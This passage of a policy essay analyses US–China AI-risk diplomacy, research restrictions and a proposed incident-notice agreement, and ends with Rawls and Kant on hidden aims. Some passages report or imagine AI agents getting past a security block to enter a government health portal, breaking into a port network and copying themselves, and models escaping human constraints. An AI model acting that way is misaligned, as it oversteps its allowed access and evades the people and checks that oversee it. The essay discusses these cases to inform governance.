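Computer science, engineering, physics and other fields with military uses lost only 3 to 6 percentage points of their international share, while psychology, nursing, dentistry and similar fields lost 8 to 24. Restrictions aimed at sensitive technology should have produced the opposite pattern. Wagner attributes this to scientists putting up with a lot of trouble to keep their most valuable partnerships and letting the others go. She also found that computer science papers with Chinese authors used fewer security-sensitive words after 2018, which suggests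 that some researchers changed their descriptions more than their research. But she does not claim to measure the effect of policy, and her figures cannot show whether Chinese scientists replaced American partners with European ones.

### The case for the restrictions

In September 2024 the Republican-led House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that federally funded research had helped China advance in hypersonic weapons, nuclear weapons, AI and semiconductors. Its chair, John Moolenaar, said that this research collaboration "directly facilitates" China's military modernisation and that the administration should not renew the science agreement, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the theory's terms, this was a securitizing move that partly succeeded. The House passed a bill to increase congressional control over such agreements, and the Biden administration renewed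 the science agreement but removed the sensitive fields.

The committee could cite real cases. In November 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft engine technology. He used academic exchange as cover for part of the plot, arranging for an engineer to be invited to give a talk at a Chinese university.

Exchange between the two countries is also lopsided. In 2023 about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States, while fewer than 500 American students were in China. Defenders of cooperation reply that China could read most of the research without any agreement, because it is published anyway. Publication does share the results, but people who work together in a laboratory also pick up skills that never appear in a paper.

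The restrictions make the most sense for work that could quickly lead to a weapon, and are much harder to defend for work in nursing. They also deprive the United States of information, because American scientists who work with Chinese laboratories learn what those laboratories can do.

### China's own restrictions

China has restricted research too. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 China cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and that it reportedly withheld influenza strains that American vaccine makers needed. CSIS says working with data in China has become harder since the 2021 Data Security Law. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The wider counter-espionage law followed that summer.

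Restrictions on people now extend to AI as well. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. In September 2025, Times Higher Education's *White House warning takes ‘binary view of China research threat’* (2025) described China as more concerned with protecting its own research than with prying into others'. Each government can now cite the other's real restrictions to justify its own.

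### When dependence becomes a weapon

Haas thought that dependence between sectors would push governments toward joint management. The American political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a different result in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks of finance, communication and production tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut a rival off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

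Computer chips are the clearest example of a chokepoint. Decades of trade had spread chipmaking across many countries but left some steps to a handful of companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. China could not easily turn to another supplier, because the trade that lowered chip prices had also made it dependent on foreign companies.

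The security argument for restricting these chips is that the most powerful AI systems need enormous numbers of them, and that China's armed forces would use such systems. The drawback is that China now has a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the chokepoint much less useful. China has its own chokepoint in rare earth metals. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them, and some car factories in Europe and the United States soon had to stop production for lack of magnets made with them.

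Securitization does not always end in a complete break. In October 2025, after each side had threatened further controls, Trump and Xi agreed to suspend some of them for a year. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. A government that sells an exception does not seem to regard every sale as a threat to its survival, so securitization can evidently be reversed, at least in part. But these deals are examples of linkage, deliberate bargains over tariffs, metals and chips, and they could unravel as soon as either side stopped gaining from them.

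American companies also depend on Chinese AI. Many use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). A Chinese company cannot switch off a model already running on an American firm's computers, so these models are a weaker chokepoint than chips. But it could stop releasing new versions. The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years.

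An AI incident channel would give each government a limited way to monitor the other, and a government that expects its rival to exploit the reports will disclose as little as it can.

### Captured, or saved by being narrowed?

On one reading, the rivalry drove the 2024 changes to the science agreement, since failed joint research was not the reason for removing AI and quantum computing. The Kathmandu Post's *Science and research security in a globalising world* (2025) argues that even the word "renewal" may be misleading. In Schmitter's terms, the change was mostly spill-back, despite the new promises on data and safety.

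The other reading is that a broader agreement would have lapsed. Before the renewal, Quincy Institute's *Bridging the Divide* described a version with fewer fields and more safeguards, and said the big question was whether either country had the political will to sign it. CSIS suggests that the narrowing may have been meant to reduce domestic opposition. It did not satisfy Moolenaar, who called the extension an attempt to "tie the hands of the incoming administration" (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). But the Trump administration, which took office five weeks later, kept the agreement.

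Both readings can be right about 2024, because the agreement survived on terms shaped by the rivalry, and both governments accepted them. The readings differ more about what survived. The agreement does not oblige either government to start a single project, so Washington gives up almost nothing by keeping it, and its existence is weak evidence that narrowing worked. New joint projects on influenza or earthquakes would be much better evidence, particularly if the agencies kept them going through a quarrel over Taiwan or chips. So far there have been more calls for such work than examples of it. The agreement expires in August 2029, and by then it should be clearer whether the agencies still have a use for it.

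## Has AI risk cooperation with China widened so far?

The United States removed AI from its science agreement with China in 2024, but by then the two governments had started to discuss AI's dangers in separate talks. They now discuss more of these dangers than they did in 2023. This is only weak evidence that cooperation has widened, because most of the later steps did not build on the earlier ones.

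### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

In November 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, at a British summit on AI safety. The signatories acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness, as well as possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). They did not create a joint body. Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to begin government talks on AI.

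Officials held those talks once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI's technical risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), but issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes this as including an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The official wording does not go that far, since a government could keep to it while using AI to detect incoming missiles and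 recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

AI then almost disappeared from the official record for eighteen months. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, China's account listed AI among several fields where cooperation looked promising, but the American account was about trade. In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, where the two presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI, as Biden and Xi had done in 2023. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the visit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

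The two sides next discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York on 20 September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this their first dialogue on AI, despite their earlier meeting in Geneva. The ministry may have meant the first in a new series, but the Geneva meeting evidently had little lasting effect.

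Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows two small differences between the separate texts they published. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese "in November 2026". The American text also uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI".

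On 29 September, Trump ordered American agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing did not use it, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the subject "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, so an American reader might suppose that the two countries had agreed to discuss only those. The wording hardly matters in an announcement, but it could matter a great deal in a duty to report incidents, since an official who wanted to stay silent could argue that a faulty chatbot was not superintelligence.

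The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, without defining it, and they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for human control. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

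The table classifies each step by its subject, the authority it gave a joint body, and any political values the parties endorsed. The last column distinguishes between what governments wrote down, what people only reported, and what actually operated.

| Step | Subject | Joint authority | Political values | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | None | Human rights, privacy, fairness | Written, one shared text |
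| California, November 2023 | A promise of AI talks | None | None | Written, separate accounts |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Technical risks, global governance | None | None | Operated, one meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Nuclear decisions, military AI | None | None | Written, separate accounts |
| Busan, October 2025 | AI as a possible field | None | None | Written, Chinese account only |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise of AI talks | None | None | Reported by Chinese state television |
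| New York, September 2026 | AI, within trade talks | None | None | Operated, one meeting |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | None announced | None | Written, separate texts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails, humans in military decisions | None | None | Reported only |

### Did the November exchange take place?

The presidents certainly talked about AI in November. Whether their officials held the exchange that both governments had promised is unclear.

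In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss an emergency hotline and AI's dangers, including runaway agents, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November, he told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

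Five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next. A caption beside it still described the next round as due in November. By 5 December neither government seems to have published an account of such a round. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the White House may count the presidents' own conversation as the round. The exchange may also have been delayed, in which case the obvious next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami, where the two presidents plan to meet again.

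There is little evidence about the incident channel either. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. He is well connected, but his account was secondhand. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Nobody has reported a message being sent through it.

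### New subjects, old promises

AI risk cooperation with China has expanded to more subjects. In 2023 the governments acknowledged risks in general, in 2024 they addressed nuclear decisions, and in 2026 they agreed to warn each other of incidents. No joint body has gained any authority, so in Schmitter's terms this would be spill-around.

Even "spill-around" may overstate what has happened, because the term assumes existing cooperation to which new subjects are added. The two governments promised in 2023, May 2026 and September 2026 to hold AI talks, and they met once under the first promise. The nuclear statement did not visibly lead to the incident channel. Schmitter's test requires a strain such as officials complaining that they could not carry out the statement without incident reports, and they made no such complaint. The channel more likely came about because AI agents had started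 breaking into other people's computers.

Six of the nine steps took place at leaders' meetings, and officials held the New York talks three days before Xi's state visit began. This timing suggests that the talks depend on the leaders, but it makes the dependence look stronger than it is, because governments save announcements for summits. The long gap after Lima is better evidence. The United States got a new president, the two countries entered a trade war, and the AI talks stopped, although the need for them was presumably growing.

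The people who negotiate with China over tariffs and chips now also run the AI talks, which makes it easy to link the two. A China Daily editorial of 12 November called it contradictory for Washington to propose AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. BigGo Finance reports that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chips again just before Shenzhen, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved afterwards. Beijing did not cancel the AI talks over it, which is slight evidence against capture, but relations were unusually warm and the channel was only two months old.

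Some people on both sides hope for spillover. Bessent said that "the need to engage in new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced, which is close to Haas's argument. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) expressed hope that technological cooperation would become a new support for the whole relationship. But Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators argued Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep that lead.

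The working groups may prove more durable than the summits. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This can be tested when relations next worsen. If officials exchange a technical notice while their presidents are not speaking, the channel will have achieved something no earlier step in this record did.

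Political values appear only in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed. The steps that the United States and China took by themselves covered increasingly specific subjects, but none included political values, so this change is not value convergence.

### Scientists and Party theorists

Unofficial talks have been steadier than official ones. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since October 2023, when they met at Ditchley Park in England and called for coordinated action on AI risks. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. In Venice that September, they recommended that governments prepare for emergencies, partly by reporting incidents, and discussed ways to verify claims about AI systems. They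 met again in Shanghai in July 2025, when the governments were not holding AI talks.

The scientists proposed incident reporting two years before the governments agreed to it, much as Pugwash scientists had ideas ready when leaders wanted them. But other people had the same idea. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy for OpenAI, told CCTV that the company had discussed something like the Cold War "red telephone", and anyone who knows the hotline's history might think of it. Before crediting the dialogues, a historian would want a memo or an official's testimony showing that the proposal came from them.

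Official Chinese writing on catastrophic risk has become blunter. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

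Party officials read Qiushi to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners. It may also serve diplomacy, since it is about global governance, where China wants more influence. It appeared after the September agreement, so it cannot have caused it. The essay does support one of Haas's conditions, that the parties' expectations should be compatible, because both governments now have reason to fear losing control of AI. It is not evidence that Beijing's politics are changing.

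### Which subjects could rivals share?

If the talks widen, some subjects will be much safer to add than others. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of technical work by how much harm a country could suffer from cooperating with a rival in each.

They considered four risks. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival more than one's own side. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power grid. And a partner might use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

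| Area | Example of joint work | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to prove how much computing power a company used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols and best practices | A shared definition of an AI incident | States bend the rules to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build something dangerous | More challenging |
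| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Testing methods reveal how to get more out of a model | More challenging |

Verification is less risky because it mostly confirms existing claims. Checking how much computing power a company used, for example, does not improve its model. Protocols are also less risky because they record what all parties already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to draw out the most a model can do. Testers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers then built the technique into their products. A good test for a dangerous ability also gives a hostile developer a way to measure progress toward it.

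The ranking reflects the judgement of 22 researchers, most of them at Western institutions, who did not try to measure benefits. They also ranked research into verification, which is much easier to accept than verification itself. Engineers from both countries could develop a tamper-proof meter for AI chips in public even if Beijing refused to let Americans install one in a Chinese data centre.

Still, the ranking creates a problem for the expectation of functional spillover. Incident notices fall under protocols. If they proved inadequate, the natural next step would be joint testing, one of the two areas the researchers consider harder. The technical pressure to widen cooperation would then push the governments toward the kind they have most reason to refuse. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is a halfway step, because the two sides could share rules about when to test and who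 should do it without revealing how they test.

Siddiqui and colleagues also looked for common ground, using 44 Chinese and American documents that they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. These included laws, government policies and company papers. They marked each passage that mentioned a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. Two of them then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

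They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Both countries' documents described, for instance, the risks of unreliable systems and of users being unable to find out how a system works. This overlap is useful for choosing an agenda, since officials could start with risks that both governments already describe to their own citizens. The researchers left out international declarations for that reason.

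But two governments can use the same word for different things. Chinese and European engineers do this when they follow the same steps for managing risk. The sample is also unbalanced, with about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and it relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the new administration avoided the word "safety". Anyone who had planned talks around the shared vocabulary of 2024 would have had to start again a year later, though the risks remained.

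### Does the naval comparison hold?

Unlike the navies under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Chinese officials often could not observe an American AI incident, and they might misread the part they could see. CCTV, citing CNN, reports that an American analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that sailors were preparing to board before an officer checked the report. If the ship had been Chinese and the sailors had boarded it, Beijing would have seen armed Americans on its deck without knowing about the chatbot. Prompt notice would have helped, but only the Americans could have known that it was due.

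An admiral can question his own captains, but a government usually learns about a model's behaviour from the company that built it. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data ran into a security block, worked out a way around it and entered an Australian government health portal. OpenAI apologised publicly at the end of September. CCTV has its own reasons for choosing American examples, but the problem is not limited to American companies.

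The United States could not reliably keep a promise to notify Beijing within a day unless companies had to tell Washington sooner. The AI safety law that California passed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report most critical incidents to the state, and 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give network operators a few hours to report the more serious incidents. The Chinese rules were not written for runaway AI, but they show that the two governments could start with very different reporting deadlines.

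The third difference is that a warning about AI might reveal sensitive technical information. When an American captain signalled that he was about to fire missiles in an exercise, the Soviet navy did not learn how to build a better missile. But an explanation of how a model escaped from its test environment might help the recipient build a more capable agent or break into the sender's laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods have the same drawback. For instance, training models on human ratings of their answers made them more useful as well as better behaved.

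An agreement is still possible despite these differences, but they mean that a notice should include what the recipient should do and very little about how the model works.

### An incident notice agreement in outline

Chinese negotiators seem to want a fairly detailed arrangement. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to CCTV, the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the American plan as a direct alert channel and an exchange of testing methods.

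The illustrative outline below draws on both. Most of its clauses keep the agreement narrow, and a few allow it to expand.

| Clause | Outline | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Three kinds of incident: a model acts outside its developer's control on outside computers; AI causes or enables serious physical harm or a cyberattack across the border; an AI error brings armed forces close to a clash. Speech and political content are excluded | Narrow |
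| 2. Terms | "AI" and "SI" mean the same thing, defined by what the system does | Narrow |
| 3. Timing | Each government notifies within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and requires its companies to report to it within 12 | Narrow, but needs domestic law |
| 4. Content | When it happened, what it affects, whether it continues, how to limit the damage. No code, model weights or testing methods | Narrow |
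| 5. Questions | The recipient may ask for more, and the sender may decline | Invites widening |
| 6. Severity | Both sides use one scale and revise it each year | Invites widening |
| 7. Review | Named technical officers meet on a fixed date each year, whether or not leaders meet, and list the questions that went unanswered | Protects the agreement, and invites widening |
| 8. Use | Neither side publishes a notice or treats it as an admission of fault | Narrow |
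| 9. New subjects | These need a separate written agreement | Narrow |
| 10. Leaving | Either side may leave after six months' notice, and keeps sending notices until then | Protects the agreement |

Suppose an American company's AI agent, told to collect shipping prices, breaks into the network of a port in Ningbo and copies itself onto several machines. The company notices at noon on Monday and tells the US government that evening. On Tuesday Washington sends Beijing the addresses of the affected machines and advice on how to cut them off. Chinese engineers remove the copies, then ask how they can be sure there are no others.

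Clause 5 allows the question but does not require an answer. A good answer would describe how the agent hides, which is close to the testing knowledge that clause 4 protects. If the Americans decline to answer, the port still has its warning, and the clause 7 review records the gap for both sides to see. If the agreement had required an answer, Washington might never have signed it, or American companies might have avoided looking too closely for incidents.

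A cautious Chinese negotiator would probably worry most about Clause 6. To place an incident on a common scale, the two sides need some agreement on how capable the model was, and someone will eventually propose that they measure capability the same way. China could accept the scale but limit it to the damage done. That would make it harder to rank a near miss, in which a very capable system did no harm.

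The main omission is a penalty for failing to report, which Yuyuan Tantian wants. A penalty would be hard to enforce, because the injured party would first have to prove that the other government knew. It would also give each side a pretext for suspending the agreement whenever relations worsened. The annual review is weaker than a penalty, but the naval agreement functioned with little else.

The list of unanswered questions would also be a good test of spillover. It would be evidence for spillover if a question appeared on it every year until the governments agreed to answer it, and evidence against if the question kept appearing without anyone proposing a remedy.

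## Is it honest to sign a safety agreement while hoping that values will converge?

The outline agreement on AI incidents contains no political values, but the officials who sign it may hope that it will make China more liberal. Whether they can sign it honestly depends on what part that hope plays in the agreement and what they tell the other side.

### Four attitudes to one agreement

Suppose the United States and China sign the outline, which includes 24-hour notices and a yearly review by technical officers. The American negotiator could view the prospect of political change in China in any of four ways.

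| Attitude | What she thinks | Would she sign if China were certain never to change? | What she tells Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hope | The warnings are worth having, and it would be nice if the Chinese officers came to value openness | Yes | Nothing about the hope |
| Foreseen side effect | Officers who report accidents every year will probably become readier to admit other mistakes | Yes | Nothing, unless someone asks |
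| Declared aim | The agreement should protect both countries and also encourage a more open China | Perhaps | Both aims, in a speech or in the preamble |
| Hidden aim | The yearly review is a way to reach reform-minded engineers, and the warnings are the excuse for it | No | That the agreement is only about safety |

A person can expect a side effect without hoping for it. For example, an official who fears disorder in a nuclear-armed state might expect the meetings to loosen the Party's discipline and be sorry about it.

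It is harder to distinguish a hope from a hidden aim, because one can turn into the other. This has probably happened once the hope begins to shape the agreement. A negotiator who asks for technical officers at the review because they understand the incidents is working on safety. But if she turns down a competent officer in favour of one who is known to read foreign newspapers, she is using the review for another purpose. Outsiders can check whether each clause has a safety reason that she could give to the Chinese delegation, even though they cannot know her motives.

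### How a truce can become a principle

The American philosopher John Rawls described how people can come to share values without being tricked. He began with a modus vivendi, an agreement that each side keeps only because it suits its interests. His example was a treaty between two states at odds. Each makes sure both know that neither would gain by breaking it, but each would pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions changed.

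Religious toleration in Europe began in much the same way. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They accepted toleration because the alternative was endless civil war, and either side would have abandoned toleration if it had become dominant.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls divided the change that followed into two stages. In a constitutional consensus, rival groups accept certain rights and electoral procedures as proper rules for their rivalry without agreeing on the ideas behind them. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies find reasons within their own beliefs to support the same principles of justice. A group shows that it has moved beyond a modus vivendi when it keeps supporting the principles after becoming strong enough to do without them.

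Rawls thought this was possible because most people's beliefs are fairly loose. They can come to value an arrangement without asking whether it follows from their religion, and if they later notice a conflict, they may adjust their religion. Trust grows over generations as each side sees the other do its part. He suggested that it is hard to believe people are damned after cooperating with them for a long time on fair terms.

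Values can converge after a truce without anyone being deceived. Each group knows why it accepted the truce and later changes its own mind, and saying at the start that you hoped for this would not prevent it.

But Rawls was writing about citizens of one society whose institutions already met liberal requirements. An incident agreement contains no liberal principles that Chinese officials could grow attached to. Still, officials who at first sent notices out of self-interest might come to think it wrong not to warn another country promptly. The sign of this would be that China, or the United States, kept sending notices after gaining a commanding lead in AI. Values would then have converged on one small point, without changing one-party rule.

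### Is China "decent"?

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls considered how a liberal society should treat societies that are not liberal, some of which he called "decent". A decent society has no aggressive aims and secures basic human rights, including enough freedom of conscience that no religion is persecuted. Its members do not have an equal vote, but it consults them through the groups they belong to, and officials must give dissenters a serious answer. His example was an imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims hold the highest offices but other religions flourish.

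Rawls rejected the view that liberal foreign policy should gradually push every society in a liberal direction. He thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to pay decent peoples to become more liberal, although private citizens could raise money for the purpose. He also thought a body like the United Nations should offer no such incentives, because they would set its members against each other. Yet he too hoped that decent peoples would become more liberal, and wrote that a decent society that received due respect "may be more likely, over time, to recognize the advantages of liberal institutions".

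*Beyond Democracy Promotion* proposes a foreign policy in which Western governments start by recognising non-democratic decency, and suggests that this might lead to more democratisation in the long term. Respect offered with that expectation is still real respect if it would continue even if no change came. The same test distinguishes hoping that values will converge from secretly aiming to change them.

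Rawls took a different view of outlaw states, which regard their own interests as a sufficient reason for war or violate human rights even if they threaten no neighbour. He wanted liberal and decent peoples to seek change in these states as a long-run aim. They may publicise the regime's cruelties, deny it economic help and exclude it from beneficial cooperation. But he demanded only respect for peace and human rights, so an outlaw state could satisfy him by becoming decent, without ever holding a multi-party election.

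Critics put China among Rawls's outlaw states. *Japan's China engagement conundrum* (2020), an opinion piece in The Japan Times, says Russia and China "alarmingly resemble" such states. The strongest evidence is the mass detention of Uyghurs, which the UN human rights office said in 2022 may amount to crimes against humanity. Critics also point to Beijing's refusal to rule out taking Taiwan by force.

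The Chinese government denies the abuses and regards Taiwan as an internal matter. Its defenders can add that China has not fought a major war since 1979, and that it has an impressive record against poverty, which matters because Rawls counts subsistence as a human right. China also has consultative assemblies. But Rawls required officials to answer dissenters, and China imprisons many of them, so it would be hard to call the country decent in his sense. It does not easily fit his category of "benevolent absolutism" either, because such a state honours most human rights and only denies its people a say in government.

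One problem is that Rawls's categories fit real countries poorly. In *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice*, Foerster looked for actual examples of decent societies and identified only Oman, Qatar and Singapore. Rawls also wrote that a liberal society becomes an outlaw state if it fights for wealth or power, so the label isn't only for dictatorships.

According to the newspaper piece, Rawls thought decent peoples should have no dealings with outlaw states except joint efforts to reform them. This is stricter than *The Law of Peoples*, which leaves such questions to political judgement about the likely consequences. An incident agreement with China is therefore permissible whether China is classified as a decent people or an outlaw state, but the classification affects the declared aim. If China is decent, offering it rewards for liberalising would be disrespectful, whereas if it is an outlaw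 state, other governments may openly press it on human rights. Either way, there is little support for hiding the aim, since Rawls wanted well-ordered peoples to be open about their aims even while fighting a war.

### Would the plan survive an announcement?

The first article of Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) states that a peace treaty is invalid if a party tacitly reserves a reason for a future war. Kant had in mind rulers who are too exhausted to keep fighting and who sign while privately saving an old claim for a better moment. He said such treaties were made in bad faith. A government that signed a safety pact in order to undermine its partner would be doing something similar, though the quarrel it held back would be political rather than military.

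Kant himself hoped for political convergence. In the same essay, which he published while living under a Prussian king, he wrote that every state should become a republic, by which he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. He expected peace to spread outward from one powerful and enlightened republic, but he forbade any state to interfere by force in another's constitution.

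The essay's second appendix contains Kant's publicity test. A government asks whether its plan could still succeed if everyone knew its maxim, the principle on which it acts. If announcing the maxim would defeat the plan by provoking general opposition, the plan is unjust. One of Kant's examples is a ruler who promises another state aid but believes he may drop the promise whenever his own state's survival seems to require it. If he announced this, other states would avoid an alliance with him or band together against him.

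The publicity test can show that a plan is wrong but not that it is right because, as Kant pointed out, a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide a wrongful plan.

The American negotiator could disclose her private hope without undermining the agreement. If she said, "We want these warnings because they protect us, and we would also welcome a freer China," Beijing would be annoyed, but the warnings would be as useful as before. Disclosing an expected side effect would be harder. If she said she expected the meetings to loosen Party discipline, Beijing would probably choose its delegates with more care, but it would still have reason to send some. A declared aim is already public. Beijing may refuse to sign because the declaration raises its estimate of the danger to its rule, but that refusal would be a result of candour and would not show that the aim is unjust. Egon Bahr announced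 his hopes for East Germany in a speech, and East Germany still signed a treaty with West Germany nine years later.

The hidden aim fails because it could not be stated openly. If Beijing heard "We offer you warnings so that we can meet people who may weaken your government," the agreement would end that day.

### Secrets that negotiators may keep

The test seems to condemn too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia. The raid would fail if the police announced the date, but that does not make it unjust. Bargaining also depends on some secrecy. An American delegation that asks for notice within 24 hours but would settle for 48 cannot admit this without losing the 24-hour term.

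Some kinds of secrecy can be defended by stating their maxim more generally. The police can announce that they sometimes raid criminals without warning, and everybody knows that negotiators do not reveal their lowest terms. This defense fails for the hidden aim, because its general maxim would be that governments may sign agreements for purposes they conceal from their partners. If governments accepted this rule, they could not trust an agreement's stated purpose, and they would treat each other as they would treat Kant's unreliable ally.

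To some extent, governments already assume that their treaty partners have unstated aims, and they sign anyway. This is one reason they prefer clauses they can check. But such suspicion leads to fewer and narrower agreements, and it doesn't excuse telling a partner that an agreement is only about safety when it isn't.

The hidden aim has a better defence. The encyclopedia points out that Kant's test appeals to an ideal, rational public, while his examples depend on whether people with power would resist. If organisers announced a plan to smuggle a dissident out of China, the police would stop them, but hardly anyone outside the Party would call the plan unjust for that reason. Someone who wanted to use an AI agreement to weaken one-party rule could likewise argue that the Party's objection does not count and that many Chinese citizens would approve.

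This works for the smugglers because they promised the police nothing. But a government that signs an agreement has made a promise to the other government, however bad that government is, and has received something in return.

Most scholars of diplomacy accept some secrecy. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, finds relevant arguments for keeping negotiations secret, although transparency has become a global norm and secrecy can hide illegitimate practices. *Max Weber and the Problematic Issue of Confidentiality in International Politics* (2023) explains that Weber wanted publicity in domestic politics and confidential procedures in foreign affairs. *The ethics of secret diplomacy* finds secrecy unjustifiable when officials invoke no relevant principle, misapply the principle or fail to reflect critically. Its case study is extraordinary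 rendition, the American practice of secretly handing terrorism suspects to other countries.

Partial secrecy has its own risks. Mikhail Troitskiy, speaking about Russian–Ukrainian peace talks at the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program, argued that quiet diplomacy is often needed to make room for compromise, but that when talks are publicly known and the positions are hidden, the parties can backtrack and trust in the process erodes. The US–Chinese AI talks are also partly secret. Troitskiy proposed combining confidentiality with public signals that commit the parties. For an incident agreement, that could mean publishing the text and its purpose while keeping the drafts and the notices confidential.

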